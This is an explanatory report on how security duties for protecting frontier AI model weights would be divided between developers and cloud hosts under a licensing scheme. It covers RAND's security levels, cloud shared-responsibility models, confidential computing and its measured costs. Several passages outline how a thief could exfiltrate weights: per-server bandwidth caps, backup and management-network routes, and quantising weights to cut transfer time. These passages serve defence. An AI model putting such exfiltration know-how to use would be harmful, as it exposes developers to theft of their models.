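# Dividing security responsibility between frontier AI developers and cloud hosts in licensing

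## Who holds the model weights when training runs on rented machines

Proposals to license frontier AI training would require a company to get a public body's approval before it trains one of the most capable models. No international licence of this kind exists as of December 2026. Some proposals would make approval depend on how well the applicant protects the model from theft. That condition is hard to apply in practice because many likely applicants do not own the buildings in which they train, and often do not own the computers either.

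The developer is the company that trains the model and would apply for the licence. The host is the company that owns or operates the machines, which could be a large cloud company such as Amazon, a specialist that rents out AI chips, or the landlord of a data centre. The reviewer is the national or international body that would decide whether a training run may go ahead.

### Weights, checkpoints and their copies

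A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The usual reference on the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains why a thief would want the weights above anything else. They carry the result of all the computing power, data and research that went into the model. Running a stolen copy takes little more than some rented chips and knowledge of the model's architecture, which a thief might work out from the weights themselves. A thief can also remove any safety training the developer added.

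The size of model weights favours the defender. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. By contrast, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes research know-how as scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and says that a person can give some of it away in a brief conversation.

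A training run lasts weeks or months, and hardware fails during that time, so the developer's software regularly saves a checkpoint containing the current weights and the data the training algorithm needs to resume. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. A full checkpoint is several times larger because common training algorithms also keep two running averages for every weight, but a thief can discard those. A checkpoint from late in a run may be nearly as capable as the finished model and usually predates the safety training, so the weights have to be protected from the start of the run.

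During the run, the working copy of the weights is in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing. The software splits it across thousands of these chips, and pieces constantly travel over the cables between them. When a checkpoint is saved, the pieces usually pass through the ordinary memory of the servers that house the accelerators into a storage system, where old checkpoints accumulate. Backups put further copies on other systems, sometimes at another site. People also make copies. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected the practice to become less common.

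RAND lists additional, less secure copies of the weights among its 38 routes to stealing them, and warns that one such copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence. A developer can forbid copies on laptops without outside help, but its control over the copies in accelerators, servers and storage depends on who runs the data centre.

### Four ways to house a training run

The table shows the usual division of roles, from most developer control to least. Contracts vary, and a developer can often buy more control than its row shows. The "software beneath" is everything that must work before the developer's own programs can start: the firmware in the machines, the hypervisor (a program that divides one machine among several customers), and the management network an operator uses to restart and reinstall servers remotely.

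| Arrangement | Who can touch the hardware | Who runs the software beneath | Who employs the guards | Developer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own building | Developer's staff and the contractors it admits | Developer | Developer, often through a security firm | Meta |
| Rented space, own servers | Developer's technicians; landlord's staff for power and cooling | Developer | Usually the landlord; the developer may add its own | Anthropic (planned sites) |
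| Single-tenant cluster run by a host | Host's technicians | Mostly the host | Host or its landlord | OpenAI |
| Shared cloud | Host's technicians | Host, including the barrier between customers | Host | Anthropic, in part |

Meta is the clearest example of a developer operating in its own building. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* describes Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio. Researchers at the non-profit Epoch AI used satellite pictures and building permits to trace Prometheus and xAI's Colossus 2, near Memphis. At Prometheus, one company can order changes to the locks, firmware and training code, though it still depends on suppliers for chips and cooling equipment.

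Anthropic is moving towards using machines of its own choosing in rented space. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure* says it rented computing power from cloud providers until early 2026. By June it planned to lease and operate data centres itself, according to a report relayed in Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek account of Financial Times reporting, describes the resulting programme, "Anthropic Direct", in which Anthropic controls the chips and others build the data centres to its specification. Hut 8 is developing one of these data centres, River Bend in Louisiana, which is due to open in 2027.

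The term "own servers" needs qualifying because a developer may control servers that it does not own. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes Anthropic, based on its stock-market filing, as a firm that rents its chips, buildings and power. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. The investors Macquarie and GIC will own some new American sites and rent them to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026). Such financial owners may never send anyone near the machines. The safety of the weights depends on who operates the site, which a lease alone does not determine. The same applies to the 10-gigawatt campus that OpenAI has leased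 from a SoftBank company, reported in August in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, is an example of a cluster that a host runs for one large customer. Crusoe develops the campus and Oracle operates it as part of its cloud business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). The buildings stand on the campus of a third company, Lancium, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, which also reports that two buildings were running both training and everyday use of models in March 2026. Neither article identifies who employs the guards. At another site, in New Mexico, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Under such an arrangement, OpenAI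 would have to ask the host whether anyone had opened a server.

The host's role is even larger in a shared cloud. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* lists separate services for allocating processing power, storing weights and training data, keeping the logs that investigators use to reconstruct an incident, and controlling access. The host builds and runs all of these services, while the developer configures only its own environment. The Atlantic Council adds that newer clouds specialising in AI may lack the mature security operations of the largest providers.

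Probably no frontier developer still does its largest training runs on machines it shares with other customers. The nearest current example is the capacity Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon, though public accounts do not distinguish shared machines from those reserved for Anthropic. Anthropic also rents from Elon Musk's SpaceX. Some of its hosts, or their sister companies, train competing models, so access to the hardware matters commercially as well as for national security.

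One developer can therefore fit several rows of the table, and a reviewer would have to look at the particular run and site. A single site may also involve a chain of companies. De Andres (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hut 8 is developing a data centre in Nueces County, Texas, for which the chipmaker Nvidia holds the lease, the cloud company Lambda will provide the computing service, and Anthropic is the customer.

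Developers use rented machines mainly for work other than serving finished products. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of it went to serving customers. Outsiders cannot reliably tell which company's model is in which building. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* quotes Epoch AI's researchers conceding that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, so a reviewer would have to get the hosting arrangement from the applicant.

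### RAND's five security levels

How much the host matters depends on how strong an attacker the licence is meant to guard against. RAND defines five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. The right-hand column lists some of RAND's benchmark measures for securing the building and isolating the weights.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Physical and isolation measures |
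|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | The ordinary security of a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Guards; entry only with authorisation; a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations, insiders | Sweeps for intruders and hidden devices; dedicated machines for weights |
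| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Heavier guarding; no personal devices near the machines; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Supervision of everyone who enters; routine device inspections; a completely isolated network |

Renting helps at SL1, the lowest security level on RAND's scale. RAND observes that organisations gain a good deal of protection by using modern cloud providers, and its SL1 benchmark requires no more physical security than such a provider already has. An applicant at this level can accept the host's share of security largely without changes.

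RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, and includes them at SL3. It is mainly concerned with the developer's own employees. But a technician who works for the host and swaps failed boards during a training run has the same kind of opportunity, and the developer neither hires nor schedules that technician. Whoever controls the premises also has to carry out the sweeps or let somebody in to do them.

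At security level 4 (SL4), RAND no longer trusts general-purpose hardware at the critical points and notes that data centres may need a different layout. A developer renting machines cannot change the layout of the host's building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, notes that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks, so chips with built-in protection cannot simply replace guards.

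RAND thinks a developer cannot make up for a weak host with excellent software, because extra investment against one category of attack, such as malicious code, does not close a gap in another, such as physical access. This is the main reason the host's share of responsibility grows with the security level that a licence demands.

The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the belief that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated from personal impression, not an audit, that most developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some well below.

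### What the applicant would be promising

Suppose a licence required SL3 for a run at the Nueces County site. Anthropic, as the applicant, could show the reviewer its own access rules, its monitoring and the short list of people who may handle the weights. It could show a contract with Lambda for the sweeps and the vetting of technicians, but Lambda may in turn rely on the leaseholder or on the company that runs the building. Security specialists call each measure a control, and they call it an inherited control when the applicant relies on it but another organisation operates it. Inherited controls make up part of the security that the applicant promises, and a large part at SL3 and above. This is a problem for licensing because the applicant may not be able to inspect those controls and may learn of a failure late or never.

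RAND's levels do not resolve this, because they are written for the developer and treat the host mainly as a supplier. SL2 calls for a review of suppliers' security, and SL3 calls for supply-chain security that matches the developer's own. In its conclusion, RAND leaves the roles of the different parties for later work. IAPS says that weaknesses whose defence is spread across several vendors are among the most urgent to fix.

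In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give hosts their own role as "securers" of AI systems. They also propose that hosts check whether customers hold a developer's licence and turn away those who do not. This proposal, which is not law, would have hosts police developers, but it leaves open who would vouch for the hosts to the reviewer.

A licence could deal with the host in three ways. The first is to make the developer the sole applicant, so that only the developer answers to the reviewer. The developer binds the host by contract to operate the inherited controls. If the host fails to do so, the reviewer acts against the developer, which can then pursue the host under the contract.

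In a co-applicant arrangement, the developer and host apply together for a particular training run. Both answer directly to the reviewer, who can question or penalise either of them. The application must state which of them operates each control.

Under separate host certification, the reviewer or a body it recognises approves the host independently of any particular training run. Developers may then train only with approved hosts, and each developer's application covers its own controls and how it uses the host's controls.

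A developer that trains in its own data center is also the host, so for Meta at Prometheus a sole application and a joint one would be the same. Certification could still apply to the site. Heim and colleagues argue for treating in-house computing like rented computing, so that a company cannot escape the rules by calling itself its own supplier.

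## How cloud contracts divide security between customer and host

Large cloud providers each publish a shared-responsibility model, which divides security duties between provider and customer. A developer applying for a training licence would probably start from its host's version to work out which controls it inherits.

The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes AWS responsible for "security of the cloud", which covers the buildings, hardware, network and software that run its services. The customer is responsible for "security in the cloud", which covers what it puts on top of those services, including its programs, settings and data. Model weights count as customer data, so AWS protects the buildings and machines that hold them, while the developer is responsible for controlling who may read the files.

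Under AWS's shared responsibility model, the customer fully inherits physical controls, such as door locks, from AWS. AWS describes some other controls, such as patching, as shared. AWS fixes flaws in its own infrastructure, and the customer patches its own operating system and applications. The word "shared" is misleading because these are separate jobs on different software, and the model does not require either company to check the other's work.

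### The three models line by line

Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides the work in much the same way for its Azure cloud. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, lists four layers for itself and four for the customer. The table compares a rented virtual machine at AWS and Azure with CoreWeave's managed cluster, in which CoreWeave also runs Kubernetes, the software that spreads a customer's programs across many machines. "By implication" means that the company claims everything around that layer but doesn't name the layer itself.

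| Layer | AWS, virtual machine | Azure, virtual machine | CoreWeave, managed cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Host | Host | Host |
| Hardware | Host | Host | Host |
| Firmware | Host, by implication | Host, by implication | Host, by implication |
| Virtualisation layer | Host | Host, by implication | One customer per machine; host runs the cluster software |
| Network | Host runs the equipment; customer sets firewall rules | Host runs the equipment; customer sets its own network controls | Host: routing, perimeter monitoring, firewalling. Customer: network policies, firewalls |
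| Operating system | Customer | Customer | Host supplies it; customer chooses when to update |
| Identity | Customer sets permissions with the host's tools | Customer | Host runs the system; customer writes the rules |
| Encryption keys | Customer chooses encryption options | Customer makes the encryption decisions | Customer handles encryption and can supply its own keys for some storage |
| Logs | No entry | No entry | No entry; host separately offers to stream audit logs to the customer |
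| Data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The companies agree that the host is always responsible for securing the building and hardware, and the customer for securing the data. CoreWeave says it provides the storage volume but does not "organize, protect, or clean it up", and that its staff access customer data only as needed for critical operations. The developer must therefore protect any checkpoint in that storage, even though the host keeps some ability to access it.

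The network row of CoreWeave's list is less clear, because it assigns firewalls to both CoreWeave and the customer. This may reflect a sensible division in which CoreWeave filters traffic at the edge of its network and the customer filters traffic between its own programs, but the list does not define the boundary between their responsibilities.

A developer would also have to ask the host about firmware and logs, because these summaries do not contain enough information to complete either row of a licence application. Malicious firmware can bypass protections that the developer has installed above it, and without logs nobody may be able to tell whether a thief copied the weights.

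Companies' guidance on dividing responsibility for AI security helps only a little. Microsoft includes safeguarding a model's weights in what it calls the AI platform layer, and says that responsibility generally lies with whoever performs the task. That guidance is mainly for businesses that use models hosted by Microsoft. In a separate e-book, Microsoft says that a customer that builds its own model on rented Azure infrastructure is responsible for the model's security. In a post on its website, CoreWeave asks who owns "model weight integrity" and advises buyers to get an explicit answer before they sign.

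### How the line moves with the service

The division of security responsibility depends on what the customer rents. With bare metal, the customer gets whole computers without a hypervisor from the host, and usually installs its own operating system. OpenAI rents this way from CoreWeave, under a *Master Services Agreement* for a "Bare Metal Environment". With a virtual machine, the host runs the hypervisor and the customer runs the operating system inside the virtual machine. In its managed cluster, CoreWeave also supplies the operating system.

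Managed storage shifts more responsibility to the host. For its storage service S3, AWS runs the operating system and the platform, while the customer remains responsible for its data, encryption choices and access permissions. The customer has less to maintain, but the host runs more of the software that handles the customer's files.

A single training run can use several of these services at once. If a developer trains on bare-metal machines and saves checkpoints to managed storage, the host runs little software near the working copy of the weights but a great deal near the saved copies. A license application that described the whole run as "bare metal" would hide this difference.

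Even on bare metal, the host is still responsible for securing the building and usually the network. CoreWeave runs its networking, storage and security functions on a separate processor, Nvidia's BlueField-3, so that a hacked customer program cannot easily switch them off. This separation does not protect model weights from the host, which requires other hardware features.

The division of responsibility can also change during a run. CoreWeave normally lets customers decide when to install a new operating system or driver version, but it moves them to a supported version itself when the old one reaches end of life. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) that a provider's updates can weaken a service's security, and that the processes meant to prevent this are not foolproof. A configuration might therefore change within months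 of a reviewer approving it.

### A responsibility matrix for one training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters on a single-tenant cluster. The host owns the machines and runs the building, network and storage. The developer rents the machines as bare metal and installs its own software. The hypothetical matrix below shows how they might divide security responsibilities for the training run.

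| Control | Host's task | Developer's task | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the building | Employ guards, vet technicians, log visitors | Ask for the records | Host |
| Failed drives | Remove and destroy them | Encrypt what is on them | Host |
| Firmware and management network | Install updates, restrict its own administrators | Agree which versions may run | Host |
| Operating system and training software | Deliver working machines | Install, configure and patch | Developer |
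| Staff access to the cluster | Run the login service | Decide who gets in, remove leavers | Developer |
| Keys to stored checkpoints | Run the storage that uses the keys | Create, guard and withdraw the keys | Needs both |
| Limit on outgoing traffic | Enforce it in network equipment | State what the run needs to send | Needs both |
| Detecting a theft | Watch the hardware and the edge of the network | Watch accounts and files | Needs both |

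Most of the rows are easy to settle, but the limit on outgoing traffic is harder. That limit matters a great deal because the size of the weights is one of the few things that slows a thief down.

The weights of a model this size take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them out over a 1 gigabit per second connection takes 16,000 seconds, about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish in one night. At 10 megabits per second it takes 1.6 million seconds, about 18.5 days, which gives the defenders more than two weeks to notice the theft if they are monitoring.

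Choosing the bandwidth limit is mostly the developer's job, since only the developer knows what the run has to send out. A limit of ten megabits per second allows about 108 gigabytes a day, which should be plenty for progress reports and logs. But at that rate the developer would need 18.5 days to move its own finished weights to another site, so it will want a faster route for approved transfers. Someone has to open that route, record what goes through it and close it afterwards.

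The two companies need to agree that the cap applies to the cluster's total outbound traffic. If it applies to each server instead, a cluster of 2,000 servers capped at 10 megabits per second each can send 20 gigabits per second, enough to move 2 terabytes in about 13 minutes. The cap must also cover the storage system's backups and the host's management network, or a thief will use those instead. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model can also round the weights from two bytes to half a byte each before sending them, which cuts the transfer time to a quarter.

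The host has to enforce the limit in this arrangement. If the limit were a setting on the developer's servers, an intruder with administrator rights could remove it. It belongs in network equipment that the training machines cannot reconfigure, and the host runs that equipment. Security level 4 on RAND's scale includes hardware limits of this kind, so a developer that promised a reviewer this level of protection would need its host to install them.

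Monitoring network traffic requires both the host and the developer. The host can see how much data crosses the edge of its network, which the developer may not see, but the host needs the developer to confirm whether a transfer was planned.

Suppose each side assumes that the other has dealt with the limit. The developer reads a list like CoreWeave's, finds "perimeter monitoring" and "firewalling" in the host's half, and never asks for a cap. The host reads "network policies and firewalls" in the customer's half and leaves the connection at full speed, because the customer has paid for it. Both companies have done everything they thought was their responsibility, but an intruder who steals an engineer's login can still copy the weights to an outside server overnight at 1 gigabit per second. The host's records would show a customer sending its own data, which the contract allows, and the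 developer's would show a valid account opening files it has permission to open.

This case is invented, but NSA says the misunderstandings behind it are common. Customers often believe that the provider protects more of their data than it does. Cloud platforms carry out a customer's instructions without anyone at the provider checking them. Providers are also not responsible for detecting an attack that exploits a customer's mistake.

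### One accountable party for each activity

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has proposed a rule that would force a developer and its cloud host to discuss who is responsible for what. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), approved on 26 May, states that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, though others may do part of the work or support it. Contributors include Meta, Anthropic, Cisco, Intel and IBM, according to *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), CoSAI's announcement. The announcement describes the problem as finger-pointing after an incident, when the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model.

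The framework sorts AI systems into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It is mainly for organisations that buy or deploy AI products, and a developer training on rented machines would find it awkward to use. CoSAI's summary table for rented infrastructure marks every layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". Under CoSAI's definitions, the customer is fully accountable for a customer-owned layer, while the provider owns and operates a provider-managed one, so the table, read literally, breaks the rule.

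A more detailed table in the appendix divides responsibilities more clearly. It leaves the operating system, software frameworks and monitoring with the customer, and gives computing, storage and networking equipment to the provider. But responsibilities overlap again for training. CoSAI makes the cloud provider accountable for AI computing infrastructure, but also lists secure training infrastructure among the model maker's responsibilities. In the hypothetical run, those are the same machines. The responsibility tables also have no row for encryption keys or limits on outgoing traffic.

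The rule may still be sound, and encryption key management is a good test of it. *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the NSA, sets out the options. At one extreme, the provider creates and manages the keys without the customer's involvement. At the other, the customer encrypts everything before uploading it and keeps the keys elsewhere. A thief who broke into the storage would then get only encrypted files, but most cloud services other than storage need unencrypted data to work. Training has the same problem, because ordinary accelerators have to compute with unencrypted weights.

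Most practical arrangements fall between these extremes. CoreWeave already lets customers supply their own keys for one of its storage services, and planned a limited release of another option, Remote Key Encryption, for the last quarter of 2026. With this option, the customer's main key stays in the customer's own vault, and CoreWeave's system uses it to derive working keys that expire after a set time. If the customer withdraws permission, the next attempt to derive a key fails.

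The one-party rule works here if the activities are defined narrowly enough. The developer can be responsible for guarding the main key and deciding when to withdraw it, and the host for discarding each working key on time. But the result that would matter for a licence is that no outsider can read the checkpoints, and that depends on both parties. If the developer withdraws the main key but the host's system keeps an old working key, a checkpoint can still be read. A table that assigns "key management" to one party would not show this dependence.

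NSA and CISA note that a cloud provider sometimes uses a third company's key service, and that the customer may not know how the two companies have divided the work. They add that providers often don't guarantee that a deleted key has been destroyed until several months later. Cloud storage frequently erases data by destroying its key, so an old checkpoint that the developer believes it has deleted could remain recoverable for much of that time.

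Responsibility for detecting incidents is harder to divide. If a technician removes a drive, the host can notice. If someone logs in with a stolen password at an odd hour, the developer is more likely to notice. A slow leak over 18 days may show up only when someone compares the host's traffic records with the developer's list of planned transfers. Either company would struggle with sole accountability for detection, because the host cannot tell a theft from a backup and the developer does not hold the traffic records.

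NSA, unlike CoSAI, says that customer and provider are both accountable for securing cloud environments. This describes the work more accurately but is less useful to a reviewer, who needs to know whom to call. The two positions can be combined. The host could be accountable for sending its traffic records within, say, ten minutes, and the developer for comparing them with its plans and raising the alarm. One of them would also have to be accountable for the combined result, including regular tests that the arrangement works. The developer is the more natural choice because it knows which transfers are legitimate, but it could accept that duty only if the contract gave it the host's records.

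### What these documents can prove

A shared-responsibility model states who is responsible for each security task, but not whether they have done it. The AWS and Microsoft models are general explanations for all customers, while CoreWeave's *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* is part of its terms of service. CoSAI publishes its framework outside its standards track and without any warranty. The framework sets no penalties and leaves those to contracts and regulators.

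For a large training run, the individual contract matters more than the public model. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, for example, incorporates an exhibit called "Security Standards". A reviewer would want to read such exhibits in full, but public filings may not be enough. The published version of CoreWeave's OpenAI contract omits passages that CoreWeave treats as confidential. The reviewer is also not a party to these agreements, so it could not normally enforce them against the host.

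Contracts also tend to deal with security failures by setting out who pays for them. In one customer agreement that CoreWeave filed for its stock-market listing, the company promises to cover the customer's losses from third-party claims over a security incident, except to the extent that the customer caused the incident. Such a clause gives the host a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help recover stolen weights, and after the hypothetical theft described above, the two companies could spend years arguing about who caused it.

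Evidence that a control works has to come from somewhere else. CoreWeave says in its post that claims are not enough, and it offers customers audit reports and the results of outside security tests. CoSAI likewise suggests asking a cloud provider for an independent audit report, a summary of penetration tests, and its commitments on handling incidents. These are useful, but a general audit may not cover a traffic limit that the host set up for one customer.

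The developer could easily test that limit directly by sending a harmless 10-gigabyte file from the cluster to an outside server. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer should take about 2.2 hours. If it finishes in 80 seconds, the connection is running at 1 gigabit per second and the limit is not in place. The developer could also see whether anyone at either company raised an alarm.

The test would cover only the routes that the developer's own machines can use. NSA notes that customers usually cannot test the provider's underlying infrastructure, which here includes the management network and the equipment behind the storage system. The host would have to test the routes through that infrastructure itself or give the reviewer access to test them.

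## Confidential computing: protecting weights from the host itself

Ordinary accelerators have to compute with an unencrypted working copy of the weights, so the weights stay exposed to the host for the whole training run, even if every checkpoint is encrypted.

Confidential computing closes part of this gap. The main processor and the accelerators keep the weights in memory that the machine's operator cannot read. Before handing over anything secret, the developer can check this remotely through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software and settings it is running. VentureBeat describes the attraction as letting customers verify protection cryptographically, where they previously relied on contractual trust in cloud providers. This would be even more useful to a reviewer than to a customer, because a reviewer usually can't enforce the contract.

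### How the key reaches the machine

Suppose a developer wants to resume a training run on a host's server. The latest checkpoint is encrypted in the host's storage, and the key is on a server the developer runs elsewhere.

1. The server starts, and each piece of software checks the signature on the next before running it. The accelerators, here Nvidia GPUs, run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.
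2. The host creates a confidential virtual machine and attaches the GPUs to it. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and the GPUs block the host from reading theirs. The environment contains no secrets yet.
3. The hardware measures the software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The GPU signs its report with a private key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture, as Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains. The processor signs a second report, which leads back to Intel or AMD.
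4. The key server checks both signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. It should also check that debugging modes are off, and that the reports contain a random number it has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the virtual machine. The software there decrypts the checkpoint and training resumes.

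If one of the host's administrators changes the startup software so that it copies the weights to a disk, the software's fingerprint no longer matches and the key server does not release the decryption key. The server still runs, but the weights stay encrypted.

A new training run has no checkpoint to unlock, because its weights begin as random numbers. The key server instead releases the keys to the training data and the key for encrypting checkpoints. The training software must encrypt each checkpoint before saving it, or the checkpoint will leave the protected environment in readable form.

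The arrangement also fails if the key server runs on one of the same host's ordinary machines, where the host could read the keys. Nvidia and Intel offer services that check attestation reports, but the developer itself still has to guard the keys and decide which software to approve.

Attestation identifies the software that is running but does not show that it is safe. Confidential computing would probably not have stopped the overnight theft imagined earlier, in which the intruder had stolen an engineer's login. The intruder would have been working inside the protected environment, and the software's fingerprints would all still have matched. To prevent the theft, the developer would have needed training software that refuses such logins or blocks exports. Attestation could then have shown that this stricter version was running.

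### What chip makers and clouds offer

Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, and has since increased the number of chips that one protected environment can contain. Hopper fully protects a single GPU. It also has a mode for eight GPUs in one server, but Nvidia removed the encryption between the GPUs in that mode to make it faster. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links as well.

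Support in practice has lagged behind the hardware. Nvidia's release notes for August 2025 still listed only single-GPU configurations for Blackwell (Nvidia, 2025). By March 2026, according to its own announcement, the specialist cloud company Corvex had confidential computing in production on Blackwell B200 servers, with encrypted links between the GPUs (Corvex, 2026).

Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected environment to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Nvidia says the rack is in full production.

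The large clouds' documented offers are smaller. Microsoft's Azure rents out confidential machines with H100s, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested one with a single GPU. Google Cloud's confidential H100 machine also has only one GPU (Wang, Waqas and Smith, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). In April 2026 Google added a preview of confidential machines with a Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) covers both that preview and Google's new bare-metal clusters, which scale to 80,000 Rubin GPUs at one site, but it mentions protection from the infrastructure's operators only for the preview.

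AWS's current servers use Nitro, a system that combines AWS's own control chips with a stripped-down hypervisor. AWS says Nitro gives AWS employees no way to log in to these servers or read a customer's memory. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for AWS in 2023 and found no gap that contradicted this claim, though a design review can't show how AWS runs every server today. AWS also offers Nitro Enclaves, small isolated environments that can produce attestation reports.

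For a licence, the systems differ in who vouches for the evidence. When Azure rents out an Nvidia GPU with an AMD processor, Nvidia and AMD sign the attestation reports but do not run the building. With Nitro, AWS designs the control chips, signs the reports and employs the technicians, so its signature would give little assurance to a reviewer that doubted AWS.

These offers are also an awkward fit for frontier training because most protect a virtual machine, whereas OpenAI, for example, rents bare metal from CoreWeave. Nvidia now advertises "Confidential Bare-Metal", in which an AI lab operates and verifies dedicated machines itself and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. That is close to what a licence would need, although Nvidia describes it more for deploying models than for training them. Lambda, the cloud company in the chain at the Nueces County site, gives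 bare-metal customers access to a security chip that records which software a server started with. The chip can reveal software tampering but doesn't encrypt the memory.

Nvidia's protections also cover only Nvidia's chips. Anthropic trains partly on accelerators that Google and Amazon design, and a reviewer would need separate evidence for those.

### Training across thousands of GPUs

A finished model can often be served from one server or one rack, but training a frontier model takes more space. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200, so eight of them hold about 1.46 terabytes. The weights of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example take up 2 terabytes before counting the training algorithm's own data. Training therefore has to be spread across servers, and confidential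 mode slows traffic between servers the most.

GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through network cards that read GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, because the card sits outside the protected boundary. The data has to travel from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the other GPU, passing through encrypted holding areas in ordinary memory on the way. They measured the link between GPU and processor at about 10 gigabytes per second at best. A 400-gigabit network connection, common for one GPU in a training cluster, carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the detour could make each exchange take at least five times as long.

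Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several servers, so the effect on a full run is unknown. Some of the delay would not slow training, because the GPUs can do other computation in the meantime. A newer standard, TDISP, lets a processor admit a GPU or network card into the protected environment, which should make the detour unnecessary. The processor, GPU and network card must all support it, which was not the case on their test system in June 2026.

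Racks of 72 GPUs reduce the problem because more of the traffic stays inside the protected environment, but larger clusters still connect the racks over an ordinary network. If each of the 2,000 servers in the earlier example has eight GPUs, the cluster has 16,000 GPUs and needs 2,000 protected environments. The same number of GPUs would fill about 222 racks.

Someone also has to attest all these parts as one system. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at Nvidia, mention an Nvidia solution for several machines in the summary of a June 2026 talk. They also list open problems, including inconsistent implementations, gaps in the standards for attestation policy, and the difficulty of tying components together so that an attacker cannot substitute one or pass on a genuine report from another machine.

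### Measured costs

The table gives the slowdown that confidential mode caused in three sets of tests. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model produces.

| Source | Hardware | Work | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100, Azure | Serving | Under 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Google Cloud | Serving two models | 15% and 17% fewer tokens per second |
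| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | Serving, well-tuned software | About 1.5% to 3% fewer tokens per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | Steps take 11% to 13% longer; 24% with 8-bit numbers |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, confidential throughput. The percentages in the table are calculated relative to normal throughput.

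Software explains much of the spread in the serving results. With a standard version of a popular serving program, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 34% to 39% on a single GPU, because the program waited after every step for a result to come back through the encrypted link. With another model, also on a single GPU, patches that removed the wait brought the loss below 1%. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the losses look small. Nvidia, which has the same interest, reports serving at up to 98% of normal speed.

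The training figures matter more for a licence, and better software may not improve them much. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting traffic between GPUs, while the arithmetic runs at normal speed. A 13% slowdown would lengthen a 90-day run to about 102 days. A developer might accept that as a condition of approval, but the figure comes from eight GPUs in one server, so it excludes the traffic between servers that a frontier run generates.

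### What the host and chip maker still control

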